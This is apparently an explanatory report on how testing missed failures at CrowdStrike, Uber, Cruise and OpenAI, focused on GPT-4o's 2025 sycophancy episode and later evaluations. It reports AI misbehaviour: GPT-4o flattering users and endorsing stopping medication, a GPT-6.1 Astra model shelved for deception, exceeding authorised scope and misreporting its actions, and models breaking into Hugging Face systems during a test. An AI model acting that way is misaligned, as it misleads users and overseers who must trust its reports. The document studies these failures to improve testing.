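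### How to check that a test can fail

The most direct way to check whether a test suite can detect a fault is to add that fault to the program. In mutation testing, engineers make many copies of a program, each with one small deliberate error, and run the suite on every copy. Software usually generates the errors by simple rules, such as deleting a line or changing a number. If the tests pass on a faulty copy, they cannot detect that error.

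For the named-pipe template, an engineer could take a correct version that supplies all 21 values and make 21 faulty copies, each missing a different value. The invented suite above would fail 20 of the copies and pass the one missing value 21, which is in effect the version CrowdStrike released. The engineer should check which copy passed as well as how many failed, because 20 out of 21 sounds like a good score.

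Mutation testing can be slow. Running a ten-minute test suite on 1,000 faulty copies of a program takes about a week of computing time. Some planted errors do not change what the program does, so no test could catch them, and someone has to separate these from the errors the suite should have caught. The method only shows whether the suite can detect the kinds of error that the engineers planted.

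Fault injection tests the product's defences rather than its test suite. A glossary from CrowdStrike (2024) describes it as introducing intentional errors to see how well a system handles them. An engineer could have given the sensor a form that needs 21 values and a list of only 20, then checked whether the sensor rejected the form or crashed. This would have exposed the missing length check even if nobody suspected that a real template had the wrong number of inputs.

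Fuzzing means feeding a program random, malformed or unexpected data. Suppose a fuzzer completes the form at random and puts a specific pattern in each field half the time. The chance that field 21 gets a wildcard in 12 forms in a row is (1/2)¹², or 1 in 4,096. But a specific pattern in field 21 reveals the fault only if the sensor reaches that field. If the sensor stops at the first field that does not match, random patterns in the earlier fields will usually stop it before field 21, and the fuzzer will need far more forms. Fuzzing is best at finding failures that are easy to recognise, such as crashes. To notice that a sensor has missed an attack without crashing, the tester has to know what the correct result was.

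CrowdStrike already used fuzzing and fault injection when it tested new versions of the sensor. It reports completing fuzz tests of the named-pipe template only in its account of the repairs after the crash, when it was extending those tests to other parts of the sensor that handle Rapid Response Content. If a customer had asked before July whether CrowdStrike used fuzzing, the company would truthfully have said yes, but the customer would have learned more by asking which inputs it fuzzed.

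### Which fixes address scope

CrowdStrike corrected the fault itself by making the sensor supply the 21st value. It also made several changes to what its checks cover:

- Automated tests now use a specific pattern in every field of every template, and CrowdStrike requires the same for future templates.
- CrowdStrike tests each new completed form before release, instead of relying on a test of the first one.
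- When CrowdStrike builds a new sensor, its software checks that each template supplies the right number of inputs. The first run found no other template with a mismatch.
- CrowdStrike planned a further check in the validator, to reject forms that use more fields than the sensor supplies.

The new test for every field would have caught this fault, but it might not catch one that appears only when two fields both contain specific patterns. A template with 21 fields has 210 pairs of fields. Testing each completed form before release helps because it covers the combination that customers will receive.

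Other changes limit the damage from faults that tests miss. The sensor now checks the length of the list before reading it, so a similar mismatch should no longer crash the computer, although the sensor might still fail to detect an attack. Customers can decide when and where to install new content. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that sensors can now detect repeated crashes and switch the computer to a safe mode.

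Staged rollout is the most important of these backstops. CrowdStrike now sends new content to a small group of computers first and watches for problems before sending it to larger groups. If it had sent the July update to 1% of the affected machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A staged rollout can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but those failures still affect customers in the first group.

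Staged release works only if the failure appears quickly and in the first group. Staging the March and April releases would not have revealed the fault, because their wildcards kept it hidden on every machine. The first group also has to resemble the rest. David Weston, who leads operating-system security at Microsoft, makes this point in CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*, warning against false assumptions about hardware and location. Each stage also delays protection against new attacks, and CrowdStrike sent content out quickly to provide that protection.

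Microsoft now requires the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results (Microsoft, *The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). CrowdStrike says in the same document that it meets the new standards. Microsoft is also developing a way for security products to run outside the kernel, where a similar fault would be less likely to stop the whole computer. CrowdStrike says it will consider moving more of its software there, but that kernel access remains critical because attackers operate in the kernel too.

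## Driverless cars: pedestrians outside the expected situations

An engineer could have tested each of the 21 fields in CrowdStrike's template, but nobody can list everything that might happen on a city street. Developers of driverless cars have to choose which situations to design and test for, and two well-documented crashes happened in situations that the developers had left out. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road away from a crosswalk. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

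### Tempe: a pedestrian the software never recognised

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the Tempe crash from the car's data. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was heading north at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

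The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The system tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
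| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, but partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It also predicted movement partly from how each class of object usually moves, so it predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay still. As a result, although the woman was walking steadily across the road, the software registered a series of objects that were either standing still or travelling along the next lane.

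The software assigned pedestrians an expected destination only when they were near a crosswalk. It might still have predicted from the woman's speed and direction that she would cross if it had classified her as a pedestrian throughout. But the NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it had programmed a one-second delay whenever avoiding a collision would take hard braking. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but no alarm alerted the operator. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. By then it could not, so the system sounded an alarm and started to plan a gradual slowdown. The SUV hit the woman at 39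 mph.

The Volvo had its own automatic braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber modified the car to switch this system off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two sets of radar were likely to interfere and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on, using 20 variations in how the woman walked. Assuming the sensors worked perfectly, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

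### What Uber knew and did not assess

Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. It trained its operators for this, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while testing. But Uber did not turn this knowledge into a requirement for the software. Its self-driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also had the safety manager's duties, but had no experience in safety management. It was nobody's main job to ask what the software would do when it encountered a jaywalker.

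Nor would anyone reading the company's records have had reason to ask the question. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before the crash, they had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle hit the test car. The stretch of road had no recorded pedestrian injuries in ten years.

Uber relied on the operator to make up for the software's limits, much as Boeing relied on pilots to deal with a runaway stabilizer. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. A television show was streaming on her phone, and she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down. She looked up about one second before impact, while an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

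The NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, because operator inattention is a predictable failure. People are very poor at watching for failures in an automated system, and the less often it fails, the less likely they are to notice when it does.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used video from cameras inside its cars to identify 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. But supervisors rarely reviewed the video unless someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the operator involved in the crash, although she had completed the route 73 times. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

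After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to account for pedestrians crossing mid-block. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software classified the woman correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber also removed the one-second delay and changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay on. It resumed testing nine months after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms, though only at speeds up to 25 mph.

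### San Francisco: a failure that began after the collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian crossing against the signal stopped in the road because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

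Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and released a redacted version of its review (Cruise, 2024). Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software determined which side of the car had been in a collision from the positions of objects it had tracked just before. The woman was so low and so close that the car's lidar (laser) sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The car therefore tried to pull over to the outermost lane, its response to a side collision, instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered. It was already in that lane, but a map error prevented the software from detecting this.

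The software misjudged where the woman was, but Cruise had deliberately designed the car to pull over after a side collision. According to Exponent, the collision software treated everything except vehicles as a possible pedestrian or other vulnerable person. The design therefore had the car move by itself after some collisions in which it might have hit a person. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that a car should not move until it knows where everyone who might be hurt is, including anyone underneath it. A remote assistant connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* points out that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

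Pulling over after a collision often makes sense, because a car that stops in traffic can block an ambulance or cause another crash. Cruise had already attracted criticism for stranded cars. Engineers call the intended result a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman notes that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal. The name may make it easier to overlook the hazards of the manoeuvre itself. In an aviation-style hazard assessment, engineers would have asked what happens if the car pulls over when it should not, and one obvious case is when a person is trapped underneath.

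Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the defect in similar terms. After a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path, the car might pull over when it should stay put. The recall covered all 950 driverless systems, with production dates going back to October 2021. Cruise says that with its software update, the car would have remained stationary. Cruise also created the post of chief safety officer.

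Cruise did not have to predict the whole sequence, with the Nissan, the throw and the map error, to ask whether someone might be under the car after a collision. Some Cruise staff thought it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a crash, and Koopman quotes the phrase "insane hypothetical" from the company's investigation. That may be a fair description of the whole sequence, but Exponent itself concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

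Exponent was more lenient about the first impact. It concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, and that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Yet it also calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have been early enough. The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before impact, so a car that responded at once would have had about two seconds to spare. Stanford CIS (2024) points out that the published review is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants.

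### Describing the conditions: the operational design domain

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a developer intends an automated system to drive, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. It is the car industry's version of the operating envelope that Khlaaf recommends for AI systems. In Tempe, Uber restricted its system to mapped routes on urban and rural roads other than highways, speeds up to 45 mph, and weather without heavy rain or snow. It allowed testing at night.

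The fatal crash happened within all of these limits, which described where and when the car would drive but not what people might do there. A developer can avoid snow by restricting when its cars drive, but such limits can't prevent people from jaywalking in a city.

Engineers can use the domain to generate scenarios that nobody has listed. They break it down into features, including the kinds of road users and how they behave, and combine the features systematically. One combination might be "night, 45 mph, no crosswalk, a person pushing a bicycle". But the scenarios can only combine features that someone has already thought of, so if the list doesn't include people lying on the road, none of the generated scenarios will either.

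### Searching for the unknown: ISO 21448

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers harm that a system causes without malfunctioning, because its design or abilities are inadequate for the situation. Engineers call this inadequacy a functional insufficiency. Koopman cites the standard when discussing Exponent's finding that nothing in the Cruise car had malfunctioned.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The examples below are an interpretation of the two crashes.

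| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian uses a crosswalk and the car yields | A pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk, and the software does not predict it (Tempe) |
| Unknown | Nobody has considered the situation, but the car handles it | A person is on the ground in front of the car, and the software registers a side collision (San Francisco) |

The developer has to address known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting its use, then test whether the change worked. It also has to search for unknown hazardous scenarios until it can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Sometimes only part of a company may know about a scenario. Uber's trainers knew about jaywalkers, but its software was not ready for them.

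Engineers can search for unexpected situations by starting from the system's weaknesses and asking what could expose them. Cruise's lidar could not detect much close to the car, so engineers could ask who or what might be there. Engineers can also run simulations with randomly varied details, drive in unfamiliar conditions, and go through recordings for moments when the system's predictions were wrong. In the Uber case, they could have looked through recordings for objects whose classification kept changing, even on trips that ended safely.

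These methods can work once someone knows where to look, as both companies' cases show. Volvo's 20 simulations varied the woman's speed and angle. After its crash, Cruise took about three weeks to establish whether and when the failure could recur, by reviewing its driving records and running extensive simulations. Searching beforehand is harder because the engineers do not know which details to vary. They can track how often new driving produces surprises, but a falling rate is reassuring only if that driving is varied enough to produce them.

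### Writing down the argument: UL 4600

Koopman led the work on the original draft of UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020. The standard requires developers to write a safety case that supports each claim with reasons and evidence. If Cruise had claimed in such a case that its car would never drive off with a person underneath, it would have had to explain how the car could detect the person, and would have found it hard to avoid addressing the gap in the car's lidar coverage.

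The standard relies mainly on long lists of topics and common mistakes to reveal omissions. The developer must address each item or, in many cases, may set it aside with a stated reason. People outside the company wrote these lists, so the lists may include hazards that its own engineers would dismiss as unrealistic. An independent assessor then checks the safety case. The standard does not prescribe a set of road tests or a pass mark.

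UL 4600 requires developers to monitor whether the assumptions in the safety case hold once the cars are on the road. For example, a developer might record every time a car loses track of a nearby pedestrian, whether or not a collision follows. This can reveal a gap in the safety case before anyone is hurt, if the developer chose to measure the right thing. A safety case can still leave out a claim, and an assessor who shares the developer's assumptions may not notice.

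### Why miles driven are weak evidence

Developers often cite the distance their cars have driven. Cruise described the October crash as the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in over five million miles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that, with the defective software, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

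At the higher of these rates, one per 10 million miles, the expected number of collisions of this kind in five million miles is 0.5, and the probability of none is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. So even at the worst rate in Cruise's range, a fleet with this defect would more likely than not drive five million miles without such a collision. By the 3/n rule, ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 million miles without one.

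The total distance is also a poor measure of how often the cars faced the relevant situation. If the October crash was the first in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian, the previous five million miles contained no example of what its cars would do after injuring one. Uber's 50,000 trips come to roughly 560,000 miles if each completed the 11.2-mile loop, but they all repeated the same route.

Miles driven with an operator on board are even harder to interpret, since the operator may be the only reason a trip ended safely. When a developer changes the software, it has to show that results from the old version still apply. Distance driven is much better evidence about frequent events, such as minor collisions, than about rare ones, if the cars drove in conditions like those they will be used in.

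### What regulators require in 2026

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It still requires the car to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in front of it, a useful precedent for testing events that are not supposed to happen. The regulation combines physical tests with an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety.

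In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it to the UN's forum on vehicle rules for a vote in June. The draft calls for a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring once the cars are in use. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles already combine an audit with track and road tests. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but the government does not plan to bring the full system into force until the second half of 2027.

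The United States has relied more on developers' own judgement. Arizona required no application for tests with an operator in the car when Uber was testing in Tempe, so no official had to review how Uber's cars would handle jaywalkers. Federal guidance listed 12 safety areas, but reporting on them was voluntary, and NHTSA did not assess the reports. By late 2019, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the reports and evaluate them.

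As of early 2026, no federal standard specified how well an automated system must drive, but NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, and it can investigate defects and oversee recalls. Two weeks after the Cruise crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the company's cars drove cautiously enough around pedestrians, and later closed it with the recall. On 28 January 2026, it opened another after a Waymo car struck a student, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB is also investigating that crash.

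## GPT-4o in April 2025: a known failure with no launch test

Unlike Uber, which never turned its trainers' knowledge of jaywalkers into a software requirement, OpenAI had a written rule by April 2025 that its models should not be sycophantic. Its staff had also discussed the risk, but new models did not have to pass a sycophancy test before release. That month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. The update did well in the company's checks but flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

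### Why flattery can be dangerous

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true, is often merely annoying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a summary of the episode by former US government technologists, mentions that ChatGPT praised a user's plan to sell excrement on a stick. In more worrying reports, ChatGPT endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication. When another user wrote that they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Some of these users may have been trying to provoke bad answers, so the reports show that the model could respond this way but not how often it did.

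OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its main account of the episode, that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI accepted that this raised safety concerns, including about mental health. Fortune (2025) describes more ordinary risks, such as a sycophantic model confirming a mistaken belief about health or money, or abandoning a correct answer because the user objected.

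Sycophancy tends to please the person it harms. Someone who has just heard that their plan is brilliant has no obvious reason to complain, so user ratings are a poor way to detect it.

### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier, shorter statement from OpenAI.

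OpenAI traces the problem to training. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably added to the sycophancy.

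Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it individually, but such changes can cause harm in combination. Suppose, as an invented example, that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. So if ratings started at zero weight, two changes that each added 20 percentage points would look harmless separately but together would make the model flatter users.

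The interaction between the changes explains how the model became sycophantic. But OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch, so the interaction doesn't explain why the company failed to notice the sycophancy.

### What each check could reveal

OpenAI's review process had six parts.

| Check | What it covered | What it could reveal about sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Sets of test questions on maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Only what the questions measured, and none specifically tracked sycophancy |
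| Expert spot checks | Conversations in which experienced staff judged how the model felt to use | A change in manner, if the testers recognised it as a problem |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Dangerous answers on those subjects, but not flattery in general |
| Frontier-risk tests | Whether a potentially frontier model could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or bioweapons | Nothing |
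| Red teaming | Deliberate attempts to elicit bad behaviour from frontier models or risky new products | Possibly a great deal, if a tester played someone seeking approval |
| Small user trials (A/B tests) | Ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use | Whether users liked the model, but not why |

The safety evaluations included launch-blocking tests, which stop a release if the model fails them. OpenAI also tested for hallucinations (invented facts) and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. It had no test of either kind for sycophancy.

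The focus on malicious users helps explain the gap. In a typical misuse test, a tester makes a forbidden request and checks whether the model refuses. Someone who asks "Is my plan a good one?" has requested nothing forbidden. A model could refuse every request for help with a weapon and still put a user at risk by encouraging them to stop taking prescribed medication.

Red teaming was the test most likely to find something unexpected, but OpenAI reserves it for frontier models and risky new products. The company expected the April update to be "fairly subtle", so it may not have red-teamed it, though its account leaves this unclear. If it did skip red teaming, calling the update "subtle" reduced the testing, much as calling an update "configuration data" did at CrowdStrike.

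Lack of time is a less convincing explanation. Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report, published the same month, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. But more time for the existing tests would not have added a test for sycophancy.

The user trials had a deeper flaw, because OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to help train the model and as one measure of whether the training had worked. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on that measure whether it helps people or flatters them. A larger trial would only have measured the approval more precisely. The fault could therefore raise the model's score in OpenAI's trials, whereas CrowdStrike's tests were simply unable to detect the fault in its software.

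These trials were also a form of staged release, since a small group of users tried the model first. But OpenAI was not measuring the harm in that group, so staging did not protect everyone else. Average ratings can also hide rare harm. If one user in 10,000 gets dangerous encouragement and gives it a thumbs-up, the overall rating rises slightly when it should fall.

### A rule without a test

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, contains the instruction "don't be sycophantic". Its more detailed guidance, which Georgetown Law quotes, says that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. It also says that when users ask for criticism of their work, the model should be a firm sounding board and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

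OpenAI could easily have turned this guidance into tests. A tester could ask a factual question neutrally, ask it again with a user's mistaken opinion attached, and compare the answers. To test for empty praise, the tester could submit a bad business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, including users' reliance on chatbots for emotional support, but their work was not yet part of the process for approving a release.

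Other researchers had already written sycophancy tests, and Georgetown Law links to two public sets that had been available for more than a year by April 2025. It also describes a 2023 study by Anthropic, a rival AI developer, that used 266 common misconceptions. The study found that models trained to predict human preferences often favoured a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a more accurate one. This suggested that a reward based on user approval might encourage sycophancy.

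Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argues in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy". He also asks what such tests would have shown. The question is fair because a test built on misconceptions needs a correct answer to compare with the model's, and many of the worst replies in April concerned plans and feelings, which have no correct answer. A model could correct every factual mistake and still tell a user that a hopeless start-up was a work of genius. The public tests would therefore have covered only part of the problem, and OpenAI would have had to write tests for the rest.

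A launch test for sycophancy would not have needed many questions. Suppose the old model gave a sycophantic answer to 10% of test prompts and the new one to 20%. With 200 prompts for each model, a standard statistical test at the 5% level would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Sycophancy is far more common than the one-in-100,000 failures that are too rare for ordinary testing to catch. *FIGS* (2026), a study of eight recent models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of 390 sycophancy scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64.4%.

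The design of the test would have mattered more than its size. *FIGS* used multi-turn tests, which score a model over several exchanges instead of one prompt and one reply. Of the failures it identified, 94% came after the model's first reply, as did 99% of the most severe, so a test that stopped after one reply would have missed nearly all of them. The same problem affects tests of how chatbots handle conversations about self-harm.

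A sycophancy test also needs a counterpart that checks for coldness. When the researchers added an instruction to prioritise accuracy, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate for sycophancy fell to 3.1%. But its failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5% on 110 other scenarios, which tested whether the model still gave support when it was due. Across the eight models, about half of the new failures were severe. A developer that tested only for sycophancy would have counted the instruction as a clear success.

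### Good numbers and a bad feeling

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The offline evaluations looked good, and users in the trials seemed to like the model. OpenAI considered whether to hold back the update because of the testers' subjective impressions alone, but decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was overruling its testers on the basis of automated evaluations and user trials.

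There was a case for launching despite the unease of a few staff. Their tastes may not match those of hundreds of millions of users, and colleagues can't check a feeling the way they can rerun a benchmark. If one uneasy employee could stop a release, the company might release very little, and staff who disliked a change for other reasons could easily block it.

But the trial results were consistent with the testers' concern. Users liked the model's new manner and some experts thought something was wrong with it, as one would expect if the model had become a flatterer. The trial could have resolved the concern only by measuring what bothered the testers.

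Instead of launching the update at once or rejecting it, OpenAI could have asked the testers for the conversations that had seemed wrong, looked for a pattern and written a hundred prompts to test for it. This would probably have delayed the update by days. If a bad launch does 50 times as much harm as the delay, investigating first is worthwhile whenever the chance that the testers have found a serious problem exceeds 2%, assuming the investigation would find the problem. If it had only a 50% chance of finding it, the threshold would be 4%.

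Outsiders can't easily judge the decision in more detail. Georgetown Law asks who approved the update, what results OpenAI required for a launch and how the update compared with earlier models. As of July 2025, OpenAI had not disclosed the benchmarks it used to decide when a model was ready. If a company doesn't set a threshold in advance, it can easily treat whichever results are good as the ones that matter.

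### "Our evals won't catch everything"

OpenAI's general defence is that it cannot predict every issue. It says it tests extensively before launch for severe risks it already knows about. For subtler or newer problems, such as a change in tone, it expects to learn partly from real use, and its tests will sometimes lag behind.

Part of this defence is reasonable. OpenAI could not easily have predicted how strongly several training changes would interact. It also says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. If so, the company may have underestimated how harmful sycophancy could be, because flattery does more damage in advice about a marriage or a prescription than in feedback on a poem.

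None of this excuses the missing test. OpenAI had named the failure in its rules and discussed it internally, so it did not have to predict anything new. It also did not need to know how the training changes would interact, because a test of the finished model would have measured their combined effect. The company could see how people were using its product, and growth in personal use was a reason to reassess the failure's severity.

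Users revealed the problem in about three days of real use, but they had not agreed to test anything. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it thought the change was minor, and its release notes gave little detail, so users had no particular reason to distrust a sudden increase in praise.

### From recorded results to blocked releases

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch. Its most demanding commitment was to block launches on the basis of indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even when metrics such as user trial results looked good. It also said it would offer volunteers an early trial, give more weight to hands-on testing, better evaluate whether models follow the Model Spec,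 and explain known limitations even for small updates.

These promises are hard to check from outside. When Georgetown Law reviewed them three months later, OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. The best public evidence since then comes from OpenAI's system cards, where it reports the tests run on a model at release.

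In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new tests, including one for emotional reliance, which had previously been a research topic. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, and it reported that 65–80% fewer responses fell short of what it wanted.

But a decline on a published test does not necessarily stop a release. The next month, OpenAI reported that its new GPT-5.1 Instant model did slightly worse than the October version on mental health and emotional reliance, and released it. That may have been defensible. The test conversations are close to a worst case, and OpenAI points out that measurements from live use show how common the problem is in practice. A test that can block a release may also have a threshold that a small decline does not cross.

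*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study by outside researchers, found that GPT-5 flattered users less and pushed back more than GPT-4o in the ordinary chat interface. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per reply. The researchers also tested GPT-5 through the developer interface in early October 2025 and compared their results with a test from August. GPT-5's behaviour had completely reversed, while GPT-4o's was roughly the same. The results of a launch test may therefore no longer describe the model offered under the same name two months later.

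By September 2026, OpenAI required a model to pass some behavioural tests before OpenAI's own staff could use it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these as new alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The card reports tests of whether the model lies about completed work and whether it respects restrictions. It also reports multi-turn tests of emotional reliance, in which simulated users react to the model's replies. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all of these.

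No heading in the card's chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment mentions sycophancy. OpenAI may test for it internally or as part of another test, but *FIGS* reports a 27.4% failure rate for this same model. Testing for emotional reliance is not an adequate substitute, because a chatbot can praise a terrible investment without anyone becoming attached to the chatbot.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

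On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. This is the clearest evidence that behaviour can now stop a launch. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October, in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

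*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) identifies two evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor. One tested whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised, and the other tested whether it reported the actions it had taken.

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up a model that people expected to be a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI cancelled it because of what the model tended to do, not because of its ability. Ability had been the problem with GPT-6 Astra the month before its release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded testing of that model because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI then released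 GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards.

In May 2025, OpenAI described its deception tests as mainly a way to track progress. Sixteen months later, poor results on deception contributed to its decision to cancel a release, so in this area the company did what it had promised. But by then, deception by models that act on their own had become a much more prominent danger. In July 2026, OpenAI's models had broken into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. A model that flatters people has not caused an incident of that kind, so the cancellation is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat such a model.

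GPT-6.1 Astra also did badly on tests that OpenAI was already running. In April 2025 the company had a harder choice, because its metrics looked good and only its testers were uneasy. Its promise to let such unease block a launch would really be tested only if testers were again uneasy about a model with good metrics, and outsiders would probably learn of it only if OpenAI told them.

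## ChatGPT and self-harm: single prompts against long conversations

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, but it did test its models on self-harm. According to a lawsuit over a teenager's death, it tested them one message at a time, although conversations with ChatGPT can run to hundreds of messages.

### The comparison in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. Much of the *Complaint* (2025) by their lawyers, Edelson PC, concerns what the chatbot told him, but part of it concerns how OpenAI tested GPT-4o.

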